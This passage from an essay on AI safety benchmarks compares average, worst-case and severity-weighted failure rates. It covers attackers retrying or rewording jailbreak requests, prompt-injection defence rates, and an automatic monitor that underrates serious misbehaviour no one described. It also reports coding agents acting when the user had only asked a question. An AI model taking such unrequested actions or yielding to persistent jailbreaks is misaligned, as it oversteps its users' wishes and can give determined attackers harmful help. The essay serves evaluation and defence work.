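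The benchmark's hard prompts also have to resemble the hard turns in real traffic. A random sample of those turns would represent them better than the ones OpenAI's models handled worst.

### Attackers choose the hard requests

The strongest objection to this weighting is that people who want to cause harm don't send a random sample of requests. They look for whatever works, and they try again after a refusal. Hard-tier prompts may therefore make up nearly all of their requests.

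If a model fails a hard request 18% of the time and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86%. Halving the failure rate to 9% lowers that chance to 61%, and the attacker would need about 21 attempts to get back to 86%. Having to make roughly twice as many attempts may deter someone who is bored or curious, but probably not someone who is determined.

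Attacks of this kind barely change the average failure rate. Suppose 100 attackers each send ten hard requests, among ten million turns from everyone else. At a failure rate of 18%, they get about 180 harmful answers, which adds less than 0.002 percentage points to the overall rate. Yet about 86 of the 100 attackers get at least one harmful answer.

Real attempts are not independent. If the model always fails the same 18% of requests and always refuses the rest, repeating a request ten times gains the attacker nothing. An attacker who rewords the request after each refusal could do better than the calculation suggests. OpenAI's jailbreak test directly measures how Astra holds up against attackers who adapt in this way. Astra passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

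Repeated attempts also make small differences near 100% important. On one of OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions in material from outside sources, the defence's average success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Over 100 independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds would fall from 98% to 19%.

Deployment simulation is poorly suited to estimating this kind of risk. It regenerates a single reply, so it does not show what happens when a user reacts to the new model's refusal. The sample in Williams and colleagues' study left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Someone planning a crime has a reason to prefer some of those. The researchers also point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%.

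### Choosing between average, worst-case and severity-weighted figures

The average rate is suited to measuring harms that add up across many users who aren't trying hard to cause them. It helps estimate how often people will receive hateful text or poor health advice, and how many violations a company's reviewers should expect. Mowshowitz argues this way about GPT-5.6. He doesn't much mind if someone can trick a model into a hateful statement, as long as such statements are rare in practice, and he welcomes OpenAI's move towards measuring real traffic.

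A worst-case rate is the right measure when a single success could do great damage and the attacker can choose the request. Help with a biological weapon is the clearest example. The test should allow as many attempts as an attacker could make and include the safeguards the attacker would face. A developer may need to act on the result even if the average rate hasn't changed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of its GPT-6.2 tests, in which the company reports that it changed when the models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well.

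The model's settings should also match the purpose of the test. In August 2026, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the models could do. Testing at the most common settings gives a better estimate of average behavior in use. For a worst-case test of refusals, the evaluator should try every setting that an attacker could select and report the weakest result.

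A severity-weighted figure is useful for comparing models that fail in different ways, or for deciding which failures to fix first. It multiplies each term in the formula by the harm a typical failure causes. If a failure on a hard turn is ten times as harmful as one on an easy turn, hard turns account for about 95% of the expected harm in the earlier example, and halving their failure rate removes nearly half of the total instead of a third.

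OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 as a coding agent show how severity can change a conclusion. The company replayed employees' coding sessions and graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, for example by acting when the user had only asked a question, but nearly all of the misbehaviour was mild. The two models had the same rate of serious failures, with both reaching level 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reaching level 4.

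The reliability of severity grades depends on the grader. OpenAI tested its automatic monitor by removing the description of one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3. The monitor may therefore underrate serious misbehaviour of a kind that nobody has thought to describe.

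A weighted total can also make a catastrophic failure look acceptable because many minor ones have disappeared. For the worst harms, a developer should set a separate limit that improvements elsewhere can't offset.

### What to report alongside a tier score

To relate a tier score to risk, a reader needs to know how the builders selected the items, which models they used to select them, what share of real traffic the items represent and how much harm the failures would do. OpenAI explains in general terms how it selected the challenging prompts for GPT-5.5, but identifies the screening models only as its "existing models". It doesn't say what share of traffic is this difficult or how severe the failures are. The separate estimate for ordinary traffic, which few benchmarks provide, partly makes up for the missing share.

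A fuller account can be short. For a hypothetical harassment tier, it might state that the builders kept 500 real requests that at least two of three named models failed in March 2026, and that 0.2% of a random sample of turns met the same condition. It would then report that the new model failed 89 of the 500, with 80 insults and nine credible threats, and that an attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 40% of the requests. A reader could use the earlier figures to estimate harm in ordinary use and the last to judge what a determined attacker could obtain.
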